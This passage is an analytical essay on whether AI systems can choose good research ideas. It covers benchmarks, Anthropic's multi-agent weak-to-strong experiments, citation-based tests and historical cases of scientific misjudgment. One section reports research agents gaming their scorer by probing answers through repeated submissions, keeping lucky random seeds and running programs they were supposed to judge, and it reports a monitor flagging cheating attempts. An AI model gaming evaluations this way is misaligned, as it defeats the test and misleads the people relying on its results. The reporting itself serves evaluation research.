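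Jaffe and Sherburn set every problem themselves, so Hall and Myers describe the finding too broadly when they call it a doubling every three months in AI's ability to "self-direct research". In Hall and Myers' own test in political science, the results were much weaker for choosing questions than for designing studies. In AI safety, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched researchers' preferred proposals only 60% of the time, so success at running experiments doesn't guarantee success at choosing between projects.

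The distinction matters for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the pace of AI development, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that problem choice improves as fast as experimental taste, and TasteVal provides no evidence for or against this. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a different test, InnovationEval.

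Forty hours on a fixed problem may also leave little room for originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI Researchers submitted. Most of the less efficient attempts only tuned a known recipe, while the more efficient ones mostly combined known components. None of the 540 contained a major component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so the result reflects the tasks as much as the models.

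### Nine agents and a method that did not carry over

Anthropic gave its agents an unsolved problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, their human supervisors may be unable to tell good work from bad. Researchers study a small-scale version called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supplies the answers used to train a stronger one. The aim is for the strong student to do better than its error-prone teacher. The score is the performance gap recovered:

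gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the same student achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and a correctly taught student 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the best possible accuracy, or 0.75 of the gap.

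In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat conversations and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Within five days they had recovered 0.97 of it, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

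The agents succeeded in several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues therefore question whether research needs taste, if taste means only picking directions that produce good results. Perhaps research only needs a wide variety of attempts.

But the variety came partly from people, who gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches and made much less progress. Writing the directions takes some judgement, although far less than picking the best idea. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and this worked much worse. The ideas clustered around a few themes, and many that sounded principled didn't work. The agents did better when they could change course after an early failure.

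Some of the agents' success did not carry over to new tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and computer code, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, according to Anthropic. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in code. It relied on the student's existing knowledge, which included much less about judging code.

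The team then tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. The method raised the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the one described in the full report had recovered 0.78 of the gap, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the best method. Wen and colleagues suspect they set the trial up poorly, because the method depends on a signal from the larger model that was too faint in the form they used. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents used to develop them.

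The agents also exploited the scoring system. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so an agent could change one answer, see whether its score rose, and learn the correct answer without solving the problem. Other agents trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but nobody on the team had predicted any of these tricks.

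In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger trial in which the methods did carry over. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. They had several tests for each kind, and the researchers kept other tests hidden until the end. The best methods also improved results on the hidden tests and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

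For deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from experienced researchers closed 20%. This difference reflects the agents' chance to experiment more than the quality of anyone's ideas. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise a proposal after seeing how it did, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one human idea was good despite the low average.

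The methods developed against several tests at once may have carried over better for that reason, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to be sure. In both trials, people decided what counted as success. In the later trial they also relied on public tests, and Anthropic points out that some kinds of misbehaviour are too rare or too new to have a public test.

### A staged trial of 64 ideas

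A laboratory doesn't have to choose between a quick look at every idea and a full project for each. It can start with short experiments and give more time only to the ideas that do well. Engineers who tune machine-learning systems use a similar scheme called successive halving. With 64 ideas, it might look like this:

| Stage | Ideas | Hours per idea | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
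| 2 | best 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 3 | best 4 | 32 | 128 |

The whole trial takes 384 hours. Carrying out all 64 ideas at 103 hours each would take 6,592 hours, about 17 times as long. The laboratory could use some of the hours it saves to carry out the winning idea in full.

The saving is worthwhile only if the early results are informative. Suppose that both the two-hour results and the results of full projects follow bell curves. The chance that the best of the 64 ideas survives the first cut then depends on the correlation between the two:

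| Correlation between two-hour and full results | Chance that the best idea survives |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 96% |
| 0.5 | about 71% |
| 0.3 | about 51% |
| 0 | 25% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the first stage rejects the best idea about half the time. The laboratory would still do much better than by choosing 16 ideas at random, and a two-hour experiment takes little more time than a careful review. The laboratory can estimate the correlation for its own field by carrying out a few of the rejected ideas in full.

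Chance also makes the leading ideas look better than they are. If none of the 64 ideas had any effect, and scores typically varied by one point from run to run, the best idea would still appear to gain about 2.3 points. Repeating the leading experiments with new random starting points guards against this and takes little extra compute.

Good forecasts could make some experiments unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from a description of each and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. This is much easier than judging a new proposal, because the models could see at least two earlier results on the same problem. A laboratory might use such forecasts in the later stages,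 when it already has results to learn from.

### Ideas that pay off late

A staged trial is consistently biased against ideas that need time or scale. This bias is a greater danger than random errors, which a laboratory can reduce by repeating experiments.

If the 64 ideas are ways to train a model, one of them might raise accuracy by a point within two hours and never add anything more. Another might lower accuracy by a point at first, because the model has to learn an unfamiliar way of working, then break even after eight hours and be five points ahead after 32. If 16 other ideas show any gain in the first two hours, the trial drops this second idea, which is the best in the set. Repeating the two-hour experiment would not help, because its result was correct. Starting with 640 ideas would not help either, because the same rule would drop every idea that lowers accuracy at first.

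In experiments by Wen and colleagues, methods based on reinforcement learning, or on showing a model worked examples, mostly failed on small models because those models lacked the necessary abilities. The same methods might work on larger models, but a trial on small ones would have ruled them out.

Other ideas fail early for reasons that have little to do with their merit. Wen and colleagues describe a case in which unstable training produces a terrible score. A search guided only by scores may abandon the whole research direction, whereas an agent that reads the training records can find the fault, change a setting and try again. The first stage of a trial should therefore separate ideas that did badly in a sound run from those that were never properly tested.

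A laboratory can also test each idea at two or three model sizes and look at the trend. An idea that trails the baseline by three points on a tiny model and by one point on a model ten times larger may deserve priority over one whose small lead is shrinking. The extra runs require more compute in the first stage, and trends drawn from two or three noisy results are unreliable.

Alternatively, the laboratory could fill 12 of the 16 second-stage places by score and reserve four for ideas that someone expects to develop slowly. This would still take 384 hours. The reserved ideas would also need protection at the next cut, because the slow idea in the example had only broken even by then. If the laboratory filled the four places at random from the 52 remaining ideas, a particular slow idea would have less than an 8% chance of getting one. To improve on that, someone would have to predict which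 ideas with poor early results will later do well.

Proposers could make that prediction easier to check by stating in advance what they expect after two, eight and 32 hours. For example, the second stage can refute the prediction "worse at first, then level by hour eight". Jaffe and Sherburn noticed similar behaviour when they made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions and listed the results that would make it stop. Its efficiency rose by 38%, although the margin of error includes no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%.

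These remedies all work only if the 64 ideas share a measure of success. Researchers can rank 64 ways of training a model by accuracy, but that doesn't tell them whether a better training method would be worth more than a study of why models deceive people. For some questions, nobody knows of a measurement that would be informative within 32 hours.

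## Can later papers and citations show which ideas were good?

Later papers show which ideas other researchers pursued, and sometimes whether a method worked. They are poor evidence about ideas that nobody pursued, and citations mostly measure how much attention a paper received. But tests based on later papers and citations don't require anyone to carry out the ideas or pay experts to read them.

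### How a time-split test works

Time-split tests compare ideas written from literature up to a cutoff date with what appeared afterwards. They are older than language models. Biomedical researchers used them, under the name timeslicing, to test programs that look for unnoticed links between published findings. In *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, a program worked from publications up to the end of 2005, and the answer key was 1,193,495 pairs of linked concepts that first appeared between 2006 and 2015. *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* says these tests assume that someone will discover a link soon after it becomes possible to infer it. It also warns that counting every new pair of terms that appear together makes the answer key noisy and rewards programs for making many guesses.

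Whole ideas are harder to match than pairs of concepts, because two people can describe the same idea in very different words. Researchers can use a program to measure how similar two texts are, or use a language model to check whether they share an idea.

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach. It gave seven models the earlier literature cited by each of 643 recent papers and asked for five guesses at what the paper had proposed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right with about 13% of its guesses. A team of four models that reviewed and ranked one another's guesses was right with 36%. Most of that gain came from more correct guesses about the same papers, since the team had at least one correct guess for 57% of papers, compared with 55% for the best single models. The task is easier than real research because each paper's authors chose its references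 after they had the idea.

### One idea's score in HindSight

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, added a measure of impact. The cutoff was June 2023, and the language model Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, it started from a published paper and looked up related work. For the other half, it saw only the name of the topic. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months in four steps:

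1. A program turns every idea and every paper's title and abstract into an embedding, and finds the 20 papers closest to each idea.
2. It keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum.
3. Each remaining paper gets an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × (1 if it appeared at a top conference, otherwise 0)

4. The idea receives the highest impact score among its matches, or zero if it has none.

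One idea was for an adapter, a small add-on that gives users more control over an image generator. It was matched to *IP-Adapter* (2023), which lets people prompt an image generator with a picture as well as text. Their similarity was 0.977, high enough for the match to count. *IP-Adapter* had 1,397 citations. If the most cited paper in the collection had 14,000, those citations would add about 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06, to the score, while a place at a top conference would add 0.4.

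For most papers, the conference affects the score far more than citations do. To score 0.4 from citations alone, a paper would need two thirds as many citations as the most cited paper in the collection. The median score of the ideas based on papers was 0.403, so the typical idea probably got nearly all its score from one match with a conference paper that had few citations.

| | Ideas based on papers | Ideas based on a topic name |
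|---|---|---|
| Matched at least one later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Average HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| AI judge's overall score, 1 to 10 | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| AI judge's novelty score, 1 to 10 | 6.68 | 7.11 |

The AI judge's ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly between ideas based on papers and the other ideas, but the average HindSight score was 2.5 times higher for ideas based on papers. Among the ideas based on papers, those judged more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that sound new but never turn into real research.

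The correlation doesn't show that, because it could be negative even if the judge rated novelty perfectly. Most papers extend existing work, so a new idea will usually resemble fewer of them.

The 2.5-fold gap also comes more from how often ideas matched a paper than from the impact of those papers. Among ideas that matched a paper, the averages are 0.37 and 0.28, a 1.3-fold gap. The size of the gap also depends on the similarity threshold. It was 1.1-fold at 0.93, where nearly every idea matched a paper, and 3.8-fold at 0.965. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two groups well. The ideas based on papers scored higher at every threshold, so we can be more confident that they lead than in how large their lead is.

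HindSight also doesn't adjust citations for a paper's age. A paper from summer 2023 had more than two years to be cited, while one from late 2025 had a few weeks. An idea that was two years ahead of its field will therefore tend to score lower than one that was two months ahead.

### Comparing models with whole research communities

*IdeaTaste*, from November 2026, compares large groups of proposals with the research a whole community did next. It covers four fields: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents running on six language models searched literature available up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. *IdeaTaste* used 11,566 papers from January to August 2026 as the reference for judging them.

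A language model summarized every proposal and paper in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals, part by part. Its decisions agreed with the majority of three human annotators 70% to 88% of the time, depending on the part. Rare matches count for more. If a share p of the human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has the weight

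weight = −log₂ p

A part found in half the papers has a weight of 1, and a part found in one-sixteenth of them has a weight of 4.

By this measure, even human papers from 2026 covered only 11% to 14% of each other's ideas, depending on the field, which *IdeaTaste* calls the human level. The AI proposals covered about 2%, or 18% of the human level. They did somewhat better at choosing what to cite, reaching 26% of the human level.

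The next table shows, for each part, the share of 2026 papers on automated research that had a match. Each agent had received a topic.

| | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

*IdeaTaste* concludes that models mainly struggle to turn a familiar problem into the concrete approach that researchers choose. DeepSeek's results fit this conclusion well, since it reached 18% of the human level on problems, 10% on approaches and 3% on research plans. Llama's results fit less well, because it did slightly better on approaches (35%) than on problems (28%).

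Some language models consist of many parts called experts and use only a few for each word. On a small device, most experts have to stay in slow storage, and fetching them takes time. A 2026 paper, "ReMoE", trains the model to keep using the experts it has just used. One AI proposal had nearly the same plan, so it matched the paper. Another proposal from the same AI would guess from the topic of the prompt which experts the model will need and load them early. It matched the paper's problem and motivation but not its approach. That difference doesn't show whether loading experts early would work worse.

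The human level is a demanding comparison. Each group of AI proposals had 300 members, while each field had between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers, so each human paper had more possible matches. When the researchers enlarged some AI groups by up to 17 times, matching levelled off well below the human level, so size explains only part of the gap. Human authors, unlike the agents, could also read each other's work during 2026.

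Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching but received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, which was close to the human papers' 49.5.

### TastyBench and the speed of citation

*TastyBench* avoids the matching problem by asking models to judge papers that already exist. The team started with 200 papers from early 2024 on improving language models with reinforcement learning, all with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed new methods for mathematics, coding or reasoning. For each paper, they fitted a straight line to its total citations over time:

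citations after t months = a + b × t

The slope b is the paper's citation velocity. Models then read descriptions of two papers' ideas, without the results, and recommended which project to pursue. The team turned these choices into a ranking and measured its correlation with the ranking by citation velocity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this, even when the prompt told them that only citation velocity mattered. Longer descriptions didn't help much. Gemini reached 0.525 when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. The team treats that figure as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste, and concludes only that the models are not superhuman.

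*TastyBench* is right not to call the models worse than people, because no people took the test. People might do badly too, since reviewers' scores for accepted NeurIPS papers barely predicted citations. The benchmark also includes only papers that had already attracted citations, so it can't show whether a model would recognize an idea that will fail. With 38 papers, chance alone could produce any correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3.

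### What citations measure

Citation counts depend on much besides the idea. The *TastyBench* team suspects that citation velocity partly measures how famous the authors are or how much computing power they had. Popularity also brings further citations. *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery* (2017) compared documents that had received the same exposure and found that the more popular ones were still more likely to gain new citations. Models trained on citations can learn to favor these factors along with any real signs of quality.

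A time-split test also scores an AI idea by the citations of someone else's finished paper. IP-Adapter is small, and people can reuse it with other image generators built on the same base model, which probably helped it spread. An AI idea that matches it on subject gets credit for the work of making it small and reusable.

Citations are especially hard to interpret when a paper introduces a new topic. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found no significant link between introducing a new topic and a paper's citations over five years. Papers that introduced new topics gained citations only when other researchers took those topics up, which may depend on funding or fashion as well as on the topic's merit.

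A short window makes this worse. *Qualifying threshold of take off stage for successfully disseminated creative ideas* (2019) warns that counting citations for only a year or two favours fields where work is recognized quickly, such as biomedicine, over slower ones such as mathematics. It also favours papers whose citations peak early. HindSight's 30-month window is only slightly longer. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) found that novel papers are more likely than others to gain their citations late, sometimes after decades.

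The result can depend on who is citing. Scientists tend to be slow to recognize novel work, but *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that patents cite novel papers sooner than other papers. Inventors could therefore already be using an idea that still looks like a failure to researchers.

### Had the models already seen the answers?

A time-split test is fair only if the model has had no exposure to the later papers. Restricting what it can look up is not enough, because its training data may include them.

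HindSight has this problem because its cutoff is June 2023, but Llama 3.3's training data run to December 2023. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but a margin would require the training data to end before the cutoff. The training data could include papers from the first six months of the test period, which have also had the most time to collect citations. IP-Adapter, the paper in HindSight's best example of foresight, appeared in August 2023, so the model may have learned the idea from its training data.

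Other researchers have tried to prevent or detect this:

- *Proof of Time* (2026) adjusts the cutoff to the model. It uses January 2025 for most models but September 2025 for GPT-5.2, whose training data end in August of that year.
- *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models about ten later papers each. None recognized any of them, but a model might still remember a method without remembering the paper.
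- *Reconstruction* looked separately at papers that first appeared after March 22, 2026, the latest date in any of its models' training data by its estimate. The team of four models was still right with 31% of its guesses.
- *IdeaTaste* included two models trained before 2026. They matched more human ideas than the four newer ones, about 3.1% compared with 1.7%.

Memory therefore can't explain all the matches in these tests, but it could still affect particular models. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 in tests on past events. The safest test uses papers written after the model was trained, and *IdeaTaste* plans to repeat its comparison each year with new papers.

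### Are the ideas that nobody pursued worse?

Even without leakage, a time-split test rewards conformity. An idea that nobody else thought of scores zero, the same as one that everyone dismissed or that someone tried, failed at and never published. Jiang accepts this limitation in order to measure whether a model anticipates real research trends.

Scoring ideas by later papers may seriously mislead a laboratory that is choosing what to pursue. If other researchers are about to pursue an idea anyway, the laboratory gains little by pursuing it too, except perhaps a head start. Ideas that others would neglect need its support most, but they score zero.

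Finding a later paper that matches an AI proposal is more informative than finding none, because someone else has in effect tested the idea. The ReMoE paper, for example, reports that its method increased the reuse of experts by 26%, which is good evidence that the matching AI proposal would have worked. But researchers seldom publish failures, so matches will confirm good ideas far more often than they expose bad ones.

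*IdeaTaste* has a reply to the conformity objection. If its unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, experts should like them. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a match on the other side. These are the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
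|---|---|---|---|
| Matched AI proposals | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Unmatched AI proposals | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |
| Matched human papers | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Unmatched human papers | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |

Reviewers expected the unmatched AI proposals to succeed least, and *IdeaTaste* concludes that these are weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. Reviewers suspected AI writing equally often in both groups of proposals, so that suspicion can't explain the difference between them.

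But that difference is small. The overall ratings are 1.3 points apart, and the gap in expected success is 7.6 points, or about 0.3 of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale. If individual ratings typically vary by one step, chance could easily produce half that gap. Some of the matched proposals also had only the research problem in common with a human paper, so the two groups were less distinct than their names suggest.

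The larger gap between AI proposals and human papers is hard to interpret because reviewers read each document's abstract. The abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, while an AI proposal can only predict that it will.

The reviewers also came from the same research community as the papers. If that community neglects a good direction because it misjudges what will work, its reviewers will probably make the same mistake. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true. Reviewers who trusted familiar approaches would have marked the unmatched proposals down on feasibility and expected success, where those proposals lost the most points. Weak ideas would also lose points on those two criteria, so the ratings fit this explanation and *IdeaTaste*'s equally well.

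*IdeaTaste*'s reply weakens one version of the conformity objection. If the unmatched proposals had included many ideas that experts would find excellent on first reading, the ratings should have reflected that. The reply can't rule out good ideas that experts would reject, and Si and colleagues' execution study gave little reason to trust reviewers' forecasts about AI ideas.

Researchers could test the two explanations without running any experiments by having reviewers rate the abstracts, with results removed, of human papers that resemble no other paper of the same year. If reviewers also gave those papers low marks for feasibility, unfamiliarity would probably be part of the reason. Carrying out 20 matched and 20 unmatched AI proposals, chosen at random, would be a more direct test. It would take about 4,100 hours of work if each proposal took about 103 hours, as in Si and colleagues'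 study.

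## How often have scientific fields misjudged promising directions?

Scientific fields have ignored good directions for decades and spent decades on others that disappointed. Historians can explain many of these cases well, but nobody can turn them into an error rate. Studies of citations, grants and rejected manuscripts come closer to providing one, although each captures only part of the problem.

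Popular stories about neglected geniuses are often unreliable. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) checked the first ten names on a viral list of mavericks whom scientists had supposedly ridiculed and later vindicated, and found most of the stories unconvincing. Continental drift, neural networks and messenger RNA are better-documented cases of misjudgment, though some of the critics' objections to each were sound.

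### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. In *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* (1915), he pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and that matching rocks and fossils lie on both sides of the Atlantic. He also cited traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now hot, such as India.

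Most geologists rejected Wegener's idea of continental drift, especially in the United States, where many of them attacked it at a symposium in New York in 1926. They had two strong objections. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener had suggested, tides and a weak force directed away from the poles, were far too small to move continents. Critics also distrusted Wegener's measurements, which seemed to show Greenland moving west by more than ten metres a year. They were right to do so, because continents move a few centimetres a year.

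Their explanation of the fossils was weaker. Many geologists believed that animals had crossed the oceans on land bridges that later sank. But continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a large land bridge could not simply have sunk, as Wegener argued.

The lack of a mechanism only partly explains the rejection. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes points out that geologists had accepted ice ages without agreeing on their cause. By the end of the 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a better mechanism, in which heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the continents. Oreskes argues that American geologists objected largely to Wegener's way of working. They believed a scientist should weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to be collecting evidence for one he already favoured.

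New measurements changed geologists' minds about whether continents move. In the 1950s, the magnetism of old rocks suggested that Europe and North America had moved relative to each other. In 1962, the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so spreading sea floor should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published this prediction in 1963, the same year that two journals rejected a paper by the Canadian Lawrence Morley proposing much the same idea. Surveys soon found the stripes, and by the end of the 1960s most geologists accepted that continents move.

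Geologists in 1926 were reasonable to reject Wegener's mechanism for continental drift and his estimates of its speed, but less reasonable to drop the whole question, because the matching rocks and the traces of ice still had no good explanation.

### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns to sort inputs into two classes. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks of this kind cannot do some apparently easy tasks. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit gives the output 1 when

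w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are weights that the unit learns, and θ is a threshold. Each input alone must produce a 1, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than θ. Two zeros must produce a 0, so θ can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

A second layer of units solves the problem, but at the time nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they wrongly guessed that extending the work to more layers would be "sterile". They described this as their "intuitive judgment" and called for research to confirm or reject it.

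The legend that the book killed the field is too simple, according to *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved. When the book came out, researchers had already run into trouble training neural networks with several layers, and money and talent were already moving to programs that reasoned with symbols. A few groups carried on with neural networks through the 1970s.

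In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributes to the network's error. Paul Werbos had described this use in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. Interest faded in the 1990s, when other methods often did as well on the small datasets of the time. It returned after a network trained on 1.2 million images won a 2012 image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

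The objection that nobody could train a useful multi-layer network was fair in 1969. Computers of the time could not have trained anything like the 2012 network, even with backpropagation. The clearest mistake was to treat the lack of a known training method as evidence that none existed. That mistake probably delayed the field by the 12 years between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 paper, much less than the 43 years between the book and the contest.

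### Katalin Karikó and messenger RNA

Cells make proteins by following instructions carried by messenger RNA (mRNA). Katalin Karikó, a biochemist, joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989 and tried to turn synthetic mRNA into a treatment that would make a patient's cells produce a useful protein. Funders repeatedly rejected her grant applications, and in 1995 the university demoted her.

The sceptics had good reasons. mRNA breaks down quickly and is hard to get into cells, and synthetic mRNA caused inflammation. Many researchers preferred DNA, which is more stable and was expected to have longer-lasting effects. But an American team had shown in 1990 that mice make protein from mRNA injected into their muscles, so the basic idea could work.

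Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman removed one of these obstacles in 2005. When they replaced one of RNA's building blocks with a slightly modified version, immune cells reacted to the RNA far less. By Karikó's account, *Nature* turned their paper down as an incremental contribution, and it attracted little attention when *Immunity* published it. In 2008 they reported that the modified mRNA also produced more protein. Other researchers solved the delivery problem by packing RNA into tiny droplets of fat. In 2020, two COVID-19 vaccines that used modified mRNA proved about 95% effective in trials, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

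Reviewers in the 1990s named real obstacles and could not have known that a small chemical change would remove one of them. Their doubts are harder to defend after 2005, because the new result resolved a main objection and other laboratories could check it cheaply.

### Supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists made the opposite kind of error with supersymmetry, a theory from the 1970s in which every known particle has a heavier partner. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, to find these partners soon after it started.

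They had three good reasons. Partners of moderate mass would explain why the Higgs boson is so light, they would make three of the fundamental forces equally strong at very high energies, and the lightest partner could be the unseen dark matter in galaxies. The first reason mattered most for the expected mass. In 1988, Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice measured how delicately a theory has to be adjusted to fit a known particle mass:

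Δ = percentage change in the predicted mass squared / percentage change in a parameter of the theory

If Δ is 100, changing the parameter by 1% doubles the predicted mass squared, so the theory matches the measured value only if the parameter happens to have almost exactly the right value. Heavier partners make Δ larger. Physicists who thought such coincidences unlikely therefore expected the partners to be at most about a thousand times as heavy as a proton.

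The LHC's main experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012 but no partners. Using data collected up to 2018, they ruled out some types of partner at masses up to more than twice the expected limit, at least in the simplest versions of the theory. Heavier partners may still exist, but they would explain the light Higgs boson much less well. Giudice himself published an essay called *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* in 2017.

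The search for supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider was a sensible test of a clear prediction, and the collider was worth building for the Higgs boson alone. The weak point was the belief that nature avoids delicate coincidences, which no experiment had confirmed at these energies. Some physicists doubted it, and a group had been betting on the outcome since 2000. Those who bet on supersymmetry paid up in cognac in 2016. If the field made a mistake, it was having so many theorists work on one solution, but nobody can say what they would have found elsewhere.

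### Papers that scientists noticed decades late

To get beyond single cases, researchers have searched citation records for neglected work. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined 22 million papers from more than a century. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts few citations for years and then suddenly many. To measure this, they draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and add up how far the paper falls short of the line:

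B = sum over the years up to the peak of (ℓ − c) / max(1, c)

Here c is the number of citations in a given year and ℓ is the height of the line in that year. Suppose nobody cites a paper in years 0 to 9 and ten papers cite it in year 10, its peak. The line rises by one citation a year, so B = 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If the paper's citations had also risen by one a year, B would be 0.

The highest score, 11,600, belongs to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, whose citations began rising sharply in 2002. No gap in the scores separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, so the number of neglected papers depends on the chosen cutoff. The top 1% starts at a score of about 33, so the imaginary paper with ten uncited years would be among more than 200,000 papers in that group.

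Chance could explain some of the milder cases. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a model in which scientists choose citations at random, and the model produced a sleeping beauty. But when Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations between physics papers, while keeping each paper's total the same, no paper scored above 30, whereas some real physics papers scored well over 1,000.

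Scientists can know about an idea long before they cite the paper often, so even an extreme score doesn't prove that anyone misjudged the idea. The list of top sleeping beauties includes Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, which statisticians were using widely long before the paper's citations took off in 2002. It also includes a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, to which Niels Bohr published a reply within months.

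Other papers became widely useful only after a later discovery. In 1958, William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide. Its citations rose sharply in 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon that chemists can make from graphite oxide. No reviewer in 1958 could have foreseen that. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A field's experts may therefore be right that a paper is of little use to them but miss its greater value to other fields.

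### How readers and reviewers treat novel work

Researchers identify sleeping beauties by their later success. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, avoided this selection by outcome by following the citations of all 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 in a large database for 14 years. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant subjects. Only 11% of papers made any new combination. Papers in the top 1% of their field for novelty were classed as "highly novel".

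Compared with similar papers that made no new combinations, highly novel papers:

- had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited papers of their field and year
- varied 15% more in their citations
- appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal
- were less likely to be among the most cited in the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on.

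Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. Novel papers also did best outside their own field, a pattern also seen among "sleeping beauties", which are papers that go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited.

The advantage is small for any single paper. If 1% of ordinary papers become hits, 40% higher odds raise the chance for a highly novel paper to about 1.4%, so a reader who expects little from it will usually be right. New combinations of journals are only a rough sign of a new idea, and more novelty isn't always better. *Atypical combinations and scientific impact* (2013), an analysis of 17.9 million papers, found that the most cited work is mostly very conventional, with a few unusual combinations mixed in.

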